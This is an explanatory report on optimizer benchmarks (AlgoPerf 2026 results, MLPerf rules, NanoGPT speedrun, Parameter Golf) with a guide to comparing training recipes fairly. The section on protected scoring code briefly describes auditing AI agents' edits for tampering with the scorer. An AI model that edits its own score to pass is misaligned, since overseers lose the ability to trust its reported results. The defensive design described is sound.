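*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won the external-tuning track by training about 28% faster than the baseline, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track by training 8% faster.

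A different version of Schedule-Free AdamW came second on the external track. It got no credit for the task of predicting the properties of molecules, because it took more than four times as long as the entry CASPR Adaptive on a modified version of that task. Without the molecule task, Schedule-Free AdamW would have finished first.

### The 2026 leaderboard

The 2026 report by Kasimbeg and colleagues covers 13 entries on the self-tuning track. Each entry used one configuration for nine tasks and ran on four A100 GPUs. AlgoPerf supports two software frameworks, PyTorch and JAX. "v2" marks a revision of an earlier entry. The last column gives each entry's place when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier.

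| Place | Entry | Targets reached | Score | Place with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.5679 | 3 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.5191 | 7 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW (PyTorch) | 5 | 0.4669 | 5 |
| 4 | NAdamW, baseline of the first competition (JAX) | 5 | 0.4506 | 8 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.4405 | 1 |
| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.4231 | 4 |
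| 7 | Schedule-Free AdamW (JAX) | 5 | 0.4108 | 6 |
| 8 | NAdamW (JAX) | 4 | 0.3844 | 12 |
| 9 | Cautious NAdamW (JAX) | 4 | 0.3143 | 11 |
| 10 | Muon (JAX) | 3 | 0.2845 | 9 |
| 11 | Lion (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.2783 | 10 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.2464 | 2 |
| 13 | Single-worker DiLoCo (JAX) | 2 | 0.1302 | 13 |

Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights over training instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, so it doesn't require the run length to be set in advance. This helps when one setting has to work for tasks of very different lengths. The winning entry still missed the language-modelling target and both image-classification targets. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, one of the two image networks.

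Missed targets matter more than speed in this scoring. Muon's PyTorch entry reached four of nine targets, which limited its score to at most 4/9, or 0.444. It scored 0.423 and was the fastest entry on two tasks, but finished sixth because it missed the other five targets.

The framework also affected the results. The PyTorch version of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 came first and the JAX version fifth, and they reached different sets of targets. Each step took the PyTorch version less than a fifth as long as the JAX version on DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition network, but 2.4 times as long on ResNet-50. DeepSpeech needs a fast JAX routine that the organizers had disabled because it computed gradients incorrectly. They are still investigating the gap on the image tasks. For the first competition, they had reduced most differences between the frameworks to within 12%.

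### The AdEMAMix entry that behaved like AdamW

AdEMAMix phases in its second, slower average of past gradients over a warmup period, because using it at full strength from the start can cause problems. The second-place entry set this period to 500,000 steps. The nine tasks were planned to run for about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so every run ended long before the warmup did.

The memory of the second average also lengthens during the warmup. Early on, this average is nearly the same as AdamW's ordinary one, and adding it changes the step size only slightly. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore describe the entry as a well-tuned AdamW. This description probably fits the short tasks best. On the translation task, the entry needed 112,742 steps, which took it 23% of the way through the warmup, so the slow average may have had some influence.

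A second AdEMAMix entry had a warmup lasting 60% of each task's planned length, so it used the slow average as intended. It tied for the fastest time on language modelling but reached only two other targets and came twelfth. This helps explain why AdEMAMix did best in the study by Semenov and colleagues, who trained only language models.

### One setting for each task or one for all

Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran 100 settings of four optimizers on every task. The optimizers were NAdamW, Muon, AdEMAMix and single-worker DiLoCo, which runs AdamW for a number of steps and then applies a second momentum update to the total change in the weights. They scored each run by dividing the task's time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, so a run that needed half the limit scored 2. If a run did not reach the target, they extrapolated its learning curve and gave no points if the projected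 time was more than twice the limit.

From these runs they calculated two averages over the nine tasks. One uses the best setting for each task, and the other uses the single setting with the best average:

$$\text{tuned per task} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_w \max_c S_w(c) \qquad\qquad \text{shared setting} = \max_c \frac{1}{9}\sum_w S_w(c)$$

$S_w(c)$ is the score of setting $c$ on task $w$.

| Optimizer | Tuned per task | Shared setting | Share of score kept | Settings averaging 0.20 or less |
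|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |

Muon was clearly best when each task had its own hyperparameter setting, but NAdamW was slightly ahead when all tasks shared one. A user who can tune for a particular model might reasonably prefer Muon, despite its sixth place on the self-tuning leaderboard.

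Much of the difficulty comes from the learning rate, which was one of the two most important hyperparameters in most cases and whose best values varied between tasks. NAdamW's best learning rates for the two speech-recognition networks barely overlapped, even though both networks train on the same recordings.

The small difference between 0.989 and 0.927 is less certain than Muon's large lead with separate tuning, because it depends on which 100 settings the search happened to include. Muon has more hyperparameters than NAdamW, so 100 settings cover its search space more thinly, and a longer search could reverse the order.

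The search ranges also complicate the comparison with DiLoCo. The highest learning rate in its range was only 3.3 times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings did very badly, and it had the highest expected score in searches of up to five trials, by a calculation like the expected best of $k$ trials. Part of this apparent ease of tuning comes from the narrow range, because whoever chose it had already excluded most of the bad settings.

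### How Muon's score rose from 0.2845 to 0.4231

The two Muon entries differed in framework, code and hyperparameters. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed these one at a time to find out how much each contributed.

The code matters because Muon multiplies large matrices repeatedly at every step. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m \le n$, each round takes about $2m^2n + m^3$ operations. In the JAX entry, each of the four GPUs did the whole calculation. The PyTorch entry divided the matrices among the GPUs, which then exchanged their results. It also used lower numerical precision and compiled the calculation.

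| Framework | Matrix calculation | Hyperparameters | Score | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Repeated on every GPU | From the JAX entry | 0.2845 | |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | From the JAX entry | 0.2969 | +0.012 |
| PyTorch | Divided among GPUs | From the JAX entry | 0.3137 | +0.017 |
| PyTorch | Divided among GPUs | From the PyTorch entry | 0.4231 | +0.109 |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | From the PyTorch entry | 0.3827 | −0.040 |

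In this order, the new hyperparameters account for 79% of the total gain, the faster code for 12% and the framework for 9%. But the shares depend on the order. Dividing the work added 0.017 with the old hyperparameters and 0.040 with the new ones. Good hyperparameters raise the score only if the run reaches the target before time runs out, and faster steps make that more likely.

The faster code helped most on click prediction and translation, where large matrices hold most of the weights. The benefit was negligible on language modelling and the molecule task, because the ordinary gradient calculation takes most of the time there.

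The new hyperparameters were better on some tasks and worse on others. The JAX entry was more accurate on both image-classification tasks and reached the target on one of them, where the PyTorch entry did not. The PyTorch entry did better on the molecule and translation tasks. The ablation compares two sets of hyperparameters that are each a compromise across nine tasks, so which is better for a particular user depends on the task.

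### The batch-normalization fault

Schedule-Free AdamW uses three versions of the weights. The optimizer updates a base version $z$, keeps a running average $x$ of it, and computes gradients at a mixture of the two:

$$y = (1-\beta)x + \beta z$$

The harness evaluates the averaged weights, $x$. This causes problems in networks that use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each internal signal and divides by its standard deviation. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch and keeps running averages of them for evaluation.

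In the original entry, the network collected the running averages while using the weights $y$, but the harness then applied them to the weights $x$. Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 with weights $y$ and 3 with weights $x$. Subtracting 2 from the signal with weights $x$ leaves a mean of 1 instead of 0, so later layers receive inputs they weren't trained on. The errors can build up over many layers. On ResNet-50, validation accuracy oscillated and stopped improving, even though the gradient calculation was working normally.

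The revised entry collects statistics in an extra pass with the weights $x$, run every third step, instead of during the training pass. The organizers had to extend AlgoPerf's interface to allow this, so the fault came partly from the restrictions meant to make the comparison fair.

The repair made training on ResNet-50 stable, but the revised entry still missed the ResNet-50 target and earned no points for it. Its score rose from 0.4669 to 0.5679 mainly because it reached one more speech-recognition target. It also finished the translation task in about half the time, although the translation model doesn't use batch normalization. The revision also changed how the optimizer applies weight decay and averages the weights, so the higher score doesn't measure the effect of the repair alone.

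### Easier targets

AlgoPerf gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure. To see how much this matters, Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored the existing runs with easier targets. They multiplied the target by $1+r$ for metrics where lower is better, such as loss, and by $1-r$ for metrics where higher is better, such as accuracy, using the same $r$ for every task.

With $r$ at 12%, Muon's PyTorch entry rose from sixth to first. At 10% it was fourth, 0.086 behind the leader. Reaching one more target can raise a score by up to 0.111, so narrowly missing a single target could explain that gap. The AdEMAMix entry that used its slow average properly rose from twelfth to second at 10%, while the one that behaved like AdamW fell from second to seventh.

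Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that loosening every target by the same percentage makes some tasks much easier than others. A 10% change lowers the accuracy target for ResNet-50 from 77.4% to 69.7%, but raises the error target for one of the speech networks only from 8.6% to 9.4%. With the looser targets, the NAdamW baseline finished click prediction in about 5% of its original time, or seven minutes instead of more than two hours, but still needed about 75% of its original time on language modelling.

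Entrants had also chosen their settings and schedules for the original targets. The rescoring is therefore weaker evidence about who would win a contest with the new targets, though it is good evidence that several entries came close to hitting more targets.

### Steps instead of seconds

Kasimbeg and colleagues also ranked the entries by the number of optimizer steps they needed instead of the time, and no entry moved by more than one place. The time per step could still affect this ranking, because a run that had missed a target by running out of time still counted as a failure. They name this as a limitation.

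In an earlier experiment, Dahl and colleagues tested SAM, an optimizer that computes an extra gradient for each update. They let it run for as many steps as the other optimizers, though each of its steps took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long. SAM scored 0.73 when they measured training in steps, but 0.12 when they measured it in time and applied the time limit.

### How much of the 2026 ranking depends on the rules?

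The leaderboard gives good evidence that Schedule-Free AdamW can work well on varied tasks without separate tuning for each one. The runner-up was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, a much stronger baseline than many optimizer papers use. However, the winning margin was only 0.049, and it depended on DeepSpeech. The winner earned almost a full task's worth of points there, while the runner-up missed the target. If we recalculate the scores from the published times without DeepSpeech, the runner-up leads by 0.59 to 0.52.

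The first competition's external-tuning ranking was less sensitive to single tasks. In their 2025 analysis, Kasimbeg and colleagues removed each dataset or network in turn, and the winner changed only when they removed the molecule task.

The self-tuning rules also let entrants, who know the nine tasks in advance, spend unlimited computing time looking for one setting that suits all of them. Dahl and colleagues allowed this because a setting that works on many tasks has some chance of working on new ones. As a safeguard, they had also planned for the organizers to choose modified versions of the tasks at random after entries closed. An entry that failed on a modified version would lose its credit for the original.

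The organizers used these modified tasks in the first competition but recommended dropping them afterwards because they were expensive and had little effect on the ranking. The 2026 scores use only the nine public tasks. The modified tasks may have discouraged entrants from fitting their settings too closely to the public ones, but analyzing the submitted entries can't measure that effect.

Entrants also know roughly how long each run should take and what result is achievable. Someone training a new kind of model knows neither. They may also care about performance on data unlike the validation set, which AlgoPerf doesn't currently test. Or they may use a machine with more memory, where a different batch size could favour a different optimizer.

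## How can a designer compare two recipes fairly?

Semenov and colleagues built their optimizer benchmark because earlier papers had followed such different procedures that their results were hard to compare. AlgoPerf's organizers could write a rulebook and run every entry themselves, but most people who compare recipes have one server and a few weeks. A single researcher can still control most of the known sources of error, though each control uses computing time.

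### Equal searches with published ranges

Before the first run, the designer writes down which hyperparameters to tune for each recipe, the range of values for each, and the number of trials, which is the same for both recipes. Fixing these in advance prevents a longer search for the new recipe, and publishing the ranges lets readers check whether they leave out settings that suit the baseline. With twelve trials per recipe, the search takes twelve times as much compute as running each recipe once.

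Giving two recipes the same number of trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning. Twelve trials cover two hyperparameters fairly well but six very thinly. Chance can also favor one recipe. Suppose that 10% of the settings in each recipe's range are good. A search of twelve random trials then finds at least one good setting 72% of the time, so in about 40% of comparisons only one recipe gets a good setting, and that will probably decide the winner. If 20% of the settings are good, this happens in about 13% of comparisons. Narrower ranges help, as long as the designer has equally good grounds for choosing each recipe's range.

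### Calibration runs and MLPerf's reference points

In a calibration run, the designer reruns the baseline on their own machine and harness and uses that score instead of the published one. This takes one run, or several if the score is noisy. It can't fix a baseline that was badly tuned.

MLPerf Training, which compares computer systems rather than recipes, goes further and publishes many reference runs for each task. NVIDIA (2026), for example, reported from the November round (v6.1) that its Vera Rubin system was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra. Such a speedup can be attributed to the hardware and software only if the training method stays nearly constant.

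According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the Closed division must use the same model as the reference code. In the task based on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, MLCommons lets them adjust only the batch size, learning rate and warmup length. The Open division allows other models and, according to Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, new optimizers.

Submitted runs must also match the reference convergence points, which are the numbers of training samples the reference code needed to reach the target. A submission that needs far fewer samples fails the check, because part of its speed comes from a better recipe. MLCommons also describes normalizing the results of runs that converged in fewer epochs than the reference.

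psyhtest, in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted an example of a failure. Twenty reference runs with a batch size of 32 had needed 215,040 samples on average. The checker allowed a submission to average as few as 206,333, about 4% less, but this one averaged 180,576. psyhtest listed two ways out. Entrants could slow their training down with a longer warmup and a different learning rate, or NVIDIA could submit new reference points. Slowing down would mean making a recipe worse on purpose to match a reference that was evidently not the best available.

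In the same log, all twenty reference runs ended at a multiple of 12,288 samples, presumably because the harness tests the model at that interval. The measurement is therefore coarse, since one interval is almost 6% of a run.

MLPerf handles chance variation by requiring repeated runs, dropping the fastest and slowest, and averaging the rest. According to Dell, the minimum in v3.0, an older round, ranged from three runs for GPT-3 to 40 for medical image segmentation. With three runs, only the middle result counts. For the more recent v6.0, AMD gives instructions for ten runs of its Llama 2 70B entry. MLCommons puts the remaining error at very roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for the others, so a 3% lead on a language task could be due to chance.

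Someone comparing recipes can't adopt the rule against fast convergence, because a better recipe ought to converge faster. But publishing reference runs is worth copying. If the baseline's developers publish twenty runs instead of one number, another researcher can check whether their own calibration run falls within the normal range. If it doesn't, the new machine or harness differs in a way that affects results.

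### Several budgets, in steps and seconds

Running each recipe for one, two and four units of time takes seven units per recipe, compared with four for the longest run alone, but it lets the designer see whether a lead grows or shrinks with longer training. Every run needs a schedule that fits its length. Settings that won at one unit may be wrong at four, and even results at four units are weak evidence about a run of a hundred.

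Logging both steps and seconds adds almost no overhead. A recipe that leads in steps but trails in seconds may have a good update rule and slow code. Reporting time on a reference system makes the seconds comparable when the runs use different machines.

#### The NanoGPT optimization track

The optimization track of the NanoGPT speedrun compares entries only by their number of training steps. It fixes the data, batch size and architecture, so every step processes the same amount of text with the same model. Entrants may change the optimizer, the schedule, the starting weights and related hyperparameters. Running time doesn't count, so entrants gain nothing from faster machines or code and aren't penalized for slow updates.

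The step count is sensitive to tuning. *Leaderboard*, a log from one workspace for AI agents, lists the track's baselines from April 2026. AdamW needed 5,625 steps. Muon needed 3,600 with a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01, and 3,500 when both settings were 25% higher. AdamW therefore took about 1.6 times as many steps as Muon, a larger gap than the speedup of about 1.3 times that Wen and colleagues measured at similar model sizes. The track doesn't require the two baselines to be tuned equally, so AdamW may have been tuned less.

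In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 GPU hours to lower the number of steps to 2,930, when the human record was 2,990. That gain of 60 steps is smaller than the 100 steps saved by changing Muon's two settings, although later gains are usually harder to find.

The agents also compared optimizers unfairly. They didn't always retune the learning rate for a new optimizer before moving on to its special settings, and Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some good ideas as a result, such as Shampoo and Soap in the first round. The record recipe from a later round uses Soap for some of the weight matrices. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. Giving every new optimizer the same learning-rate sweep and completing each run would have prevented both errors.

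Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 autonomous searches by 18 AI models, shows how much the length of a search can matter. For some of the models, the table gives the number of steps in the best recipe each had found after one day and by the end.

| AI model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
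| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days |

After one day, Kimi K3's recipe was slightly behind those of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Sonnet 5, but it finished more than 100 steps ahead of both. Sonnet 5's search was the shortest of the four, so the final results partly reflect how long each model searched. Prime Intellect therefore also compares the models at equal budgets. Human entrants had meanwhile reached 2,600 steps.

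### A score that the recipe can't edit

If a recipe's code computes its own score, a bug or a deliberate trick in that code can improve the result. The designer can prevent this by keeping the scoring code in files that no one may edit. This takes programming time but very little computing time.

Ning and colleagues used a separate timing script for CIFAR-10 and the official evaluation for Parameter Golf. In the NanoChat experiment, a protected program read the score from the run's log. Because the recipe could still write to that log, they also audited the agents' edits for changes to the scoring code.

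Protected code can still contain a fault. It can also depend on something the entrant supplies, as it did with the Scylla byte table.

### Fresh seeds for the winner

A search picks the run with the best score, and that run is usually a lucky one. Suppose $n$ recipes are equally good and their scores vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score is then better than the average by

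$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. This is the rule for the best of $k$ trials again, applied to noise alone.

| Number of equal recipes | Expected lead of the best one over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 σ |
| 12 | 1.63 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ |
| 900 | 3.21 σ |

This luck roughly cancels when both recipes get 12 trials. But if the new recipe gets 100 trials and the baseline gets 12, the new recipe starts with an advantage of about 0.9 σ that has nothing to do with quality.

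A designer can avoid selection bias by rerunning the winning recipe with seeds that weren't used to choose it, and reporting only those scores. Their average is an unbiased estimate of how good the recipe is on that benchmark. A few extra runs take little compute compared with a long search.

#### The 900-trial search

In their Parameter Golf experiment, Ning and colleagues had AI agents submit 900 trials, which lowered the best score by 0.0088 bpb, from 1.0810 to 1.0722. Any trial that beat the previous best score, by any amount, became the new best, and 36 trials did so. Some of these improvements were tiny. Trial 596 scored 1.072251, trial 746 scored 1.072246, and trial 750, the final recipe, scored 1.072210.

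djdumpling's measurement of 0.0014 nats for the NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of the noise. At 3.7 bytes per token, the figure for the larger of the contest's two common vocabularies, it is about 0.00055 bpb. The step from trial 596 to trial 746 is about a hundredth of that, so nobody can tell from single runs which of the two recipes is better.

Most of the total gain is probably real, if the borrowed noise figure is about right. The winner can't have been luckier than the luckiest of the 900 trials, so on average selection explains at most 3.2 σ, or about 0.0018 bpb, which is a fifth of the reported gain.

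The size of the gain is also uncertain because Ning and colleagues measured it from the public score of 1.0810, whereas they used calibration runs in their other two experiments. A slightly faster machine could therefore explain part of the gain. The contest and the experiment both used H100s, so this effect is probably smaller than the difference SkyPilot's agent saw between H100s and H200s. The public score may also have come from a lucky run, which would make the agents' gain look too small.

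A calibration run with four fresh seeds each for the starting recipe and the winner would have settled much of this. It would have used at most 2.7 GPU-hours, while the search could use up to 2,400, and would have added less than 1% to the number of runs.

Ning and colleagues also compared ways of organizing the agents, giving each 200 trials. Ten specialists who could read the results of earlier trials reached 1.0731. Ten identical agents reached 1.0745, a single agent 1.0754, and specialists without access to earlier results 1.0774. An error in the public score doesn't affect this comparison, because all four searches started from the same recipe. But each method ran only once, and repeating the searches might have produced a different ranking.

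#### Fresh data

New seeds don't help if a recipe has overfit the validation data. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes a competition in which one entrant set up a program to submit slightly altered parameters five times a day, the maximum allowed. This put him first on the public leaderboard, but he fell to seventh when the organizers scored the entries on private data. A designer who plans hundreds of trials should therefore set aside some test data and use it only once, at the end. That data can't be used for anything else, and it stops being a fair test if people start using it to choose recipes.

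### Independent reproduction

A second team that runs the winning recipe on its own machines can detect undisclosed choices, lucky seeds and results that depend on one computer. This is expensive because somebody else has to pay for the runs, and it requires complete instructions. For example, AMD's guide to its MLPerf entry names the software image, the settings file for each type of GPU and the commands.

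OpenAI reproduced every entry on Parameter Golf's record leaderboard. It couldn't manually inspect all of the more than 2,000 submissions, hundreds of which arrived on some days, so it built a bot that flagged submissions for people to review.

Most entrants used AI agents, and many entries made small changes to existing high scorers. Good ideas spread quickly this way, but agents copied invalid ones too. Ten high scores from entries built on the same invalid one are therefore no better evidence than a single score. A second team needs a separate implementation to catch a fault in the code itself.

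### A minimum gain for new records

Parameter Golf required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. The natural test is the one from the NanoGPT speedrun, with the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 replaced by the old record's loss minus 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.0014, a new record would need an average lead of 0.0106 nats to pass with three runs, or 0.0065 with eight.

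A margin of 0.005 nats per token is about 0.003 bpb with the contest's 1,024-token vocabulary and 0.002 bpb with the 8,192-token one. By that standard, the average improvement in the 900-trial search, 0.00024 bpb, would have been far too small to count as a record, though the total gain was more than four times the margin.

The rule keeps the leaderboard from filling up with reruns that scored well by chance. But it also treats the old record's score as exact. If luck raised that score, a challenger has to improve by enough to make up for that too.

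Small real gains don't qualify on their own, so entrants have a reason to combine several changes until the total gain is large enough. It is then unclear which changes helped. Prime Intellect's agents combined changes this way on the optimization track, where they tended to add components and rarely removed any. When they tested the record recipe with one component removed at a time and retuned some settings, they found that some components had been making the recipe worse, and they saved about 20 more steps.

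### Weak and strong baselines

Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried to find out which techniques had helped in Parameter Golf. They took 1,430 entries with usable scores, searched the descriptions for 84 techniques, and computed for each technique $k$

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean bpb without } k - \text{mean bpb with } k$$

A positive value means that entries with the technique scored better on average. GPTQ, which stores weights in fewer bits, had a value of 0.155, and the compression program Brotli had 0.149. These can't be separate contributions, because at least ten techniques had values above 0.14 and the whole contest lowered the verified record by only 0.166, from 1.2244 to 1.058.

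Timing explains much of this. A technique that became popular late appears mostly in entries that already contained everything discovered earlier, while the entries without it are mostly old and weak. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore repeated the calculation with only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. Almost every gain fell to about zero or became slightly negative, including those of GPTQ and Brotli. Four techniques kept gains of 0.025 to 0.032.

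Part of this shrinkage is automatic, because the 1.10 limit selects entries by the same score that the technique is supposed to change. Suppose that scores without the technique are spread evenly from 1.05 to 1.25, and that the technique lowers every score by 0.05. Across all entries, the average is 1.15 without the technique and 1.10 with it. Among entries below 1.10, the averages are 1.075 and 1.05, a difference of only half the true effect.

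One technique, n-gram backoff, kept a large gain of 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10). It predicts the next token from what followed the same few tokens before, and uses a shorter sequence when it finds no match. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that it helped even strong entries. However, the entries without it average less than 1.10, so those with it must average less than 1.02, which is better than the best score OpenAI accepted, 1.057. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from scores that OpenAI never verified, and faulty scoring could have produced some of them.

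Paudel and Sheshappanavar state that their measure shows correlation and that only controlled tests, in which a researcher reruns a strong entry with one technique switched off, could show cause. They cite Narang and colleagues, who in 2021 tested dozens of published changes to language-model architecture under matched conditions and found that almost none reliably beat the original. Both results suggest testing a new recipe against the strongest baseline available, since a technique may only fix a weakness that better recipes no longer have.

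### A plan for 40 runs

A designer with two recipes and enough computing time for 40 runs could divide the runs as follows, where one unit is the length of a short run.

| Stage | Runs | Length of each run | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 12 settings of each recipe | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Longer budgets: best two settings of each recipe | 8 | Four runs of 2 and four of 4 | 24 |
| Confirmation: four fresh seeds of each recipe's final setting | 8 | 4 | 32 |

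With short runs of ten minutes, the total of 80 units takes a little over 13 hours on one server.

The designer publishes both search ranges first and includes each recipe's recommended settings among its twelve trials. If a recipe's best learning rate lies at the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow, and both recipes should get the same number of extra trials. The designer keeps two settings per recipe from the short runs, which gives some protection against choosing one that wins only in short runs, and the better of the two at four units becomes the recipe's final setting. If one of the three lengths matches the training length used for the baseline's published result, a run with the published settings also serves as a calibration run.

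Suppose the losses come out like this:

| | Baseline A | New recipe B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run at 1 unit | 3.520 | 3.500 | 0.020 |
| Best run at 2 units | 3.398 | 3.385 | 0.013 |
| Best run at 4 units | 3.284 | 3.276 | 0.008 |
| Mean of four fresh seeds at 4 units | 3.2847 | 3.2790 | 0.0057 |

B's lead drops from 0.008 to 0.0057 in the last row although the settings are the same, because the run that won the selection was a little lucky. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.0010, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is

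$$0.0057 \pm 2.45 \times 0.0010 \times \sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14} \;=\; 0.0057 \pm 0.0017$$

The designer can conclude that B's final setting is better than A's at this length, but whether to prefer B depends on how it will be used. B's lead shrinks with each longer run, so it might be gone at eight or sixteen units. By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, with an exponent of 0.05, the loss difference of 0.0057 is equivalent to about 3.5% of the computation. If B's steps take 5% longer than A's, A is the better choice for anyone who pays by the hour.

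A designer should fix the decision rule before the first run. A sensible rule is to prefer B only if it leads at both longer budgets and the whole confidence interval for its gain, computed from the fresh seeds, lies above the smallest gain worth having. A user who cares about training time would apply the same rule to runs of equal time. If B doesn't pass, the result is a tie, and the simpler or better-known recipe is the reasonable choice.

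A forty-run comparison can still miss real differences. With four seeds per recipe, a conventional test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The interval also reflects only the variation between seeds. A different set of twelve trials might have found a better setting for A, and measuring that requires repeating the search, as AlgoPerf did on its external-tuning track. Repeating the tuning stage once would add 24 runs.

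### When equal tuning costs too much

A common objection is that nobody can afford this for a large model. MLCommons says that MLPerf's task based on Llama 3.1 405B needed at least 256 GPUs for one submission, and few organizations could run a task that size twelve times for each of two recipes.

A designer can do most of the tuning on small models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model one-tenth the size, trained on one-tenth as much text, takes about 1% as much compute. Adding twenty-four tuning runs at that size to one large run of each recipe raises the total compute from 2 large runs to about 2.24.

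This works only if the designer can work out good settings for the large model from those of the small one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Copying the numbers is usually wrong. Take a square weight matrix with $n$ inputs, each of size about 1, and a learning rate $\eta$. An Adam-style update changes every weight by about $\eta$. When these changes line up with the inputs, their effects add up:

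$$\text{change in each output} \approx \eta\, n$$

A layer twice as wide therefore needs about half the learning rate. Muon's update has singular values of about 1, so it turns an input vector of length $\sqrt{n}$ into a change of length $\eta\sqrt{n}$. Spread over $n$ outputs, that is

$$\text{change in each output} \approx \frac{\eta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n}} = \eta$$

The learning rate can then stay the same as the layer grows. A researcher who tunes both optimizers at a width of 512 and applies AdamW's scaling rule to both at 4,096 sets Muon's learning rate eight times too low. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that incorrect scaling eliminated the speedup of matrix-based optimizers. Some versions of Muon include their own scaling factor, so the correct rule depends on the implementation.

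When no rule exists, the designer can tune at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, as Wen and colleagues did. Their extrapolation error for AdamW was small enough for most purposes but close to some of the leads they measured. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an online write-up of what appear to be the same experiments, warns that a speedup can shrink when one hyperparameter is slightly off.

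A rule for transferring hyperparameters across model widths also doesn't give the best weight decay for a run ten times as long, or the best warmup for a larger batch. Google's *Learning rate*, a page of tuning advice, advises against copying a schedule from another project, because the best schedule depends on many other settings. It recommends copying the procedure that produced the schedule instead. Even with good settings for the large model, the ranking from small models may not hold, because one recipe may gain more from size, which only large runs can show.

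A designer who has enough compute for six large runs can test each recipe at its predicted learning rate, at half that rate and at double it. If a recipe does much better at half or double the predicted rate, transfer has failed for that recipe and the comparison isn't yet fair. With only one large run per recipe, the designer is comparing each recipe combined with its transfer rule, and should count a small lead as a tie. A designer who can't do any large runs can still make a well-supported claim about small models.
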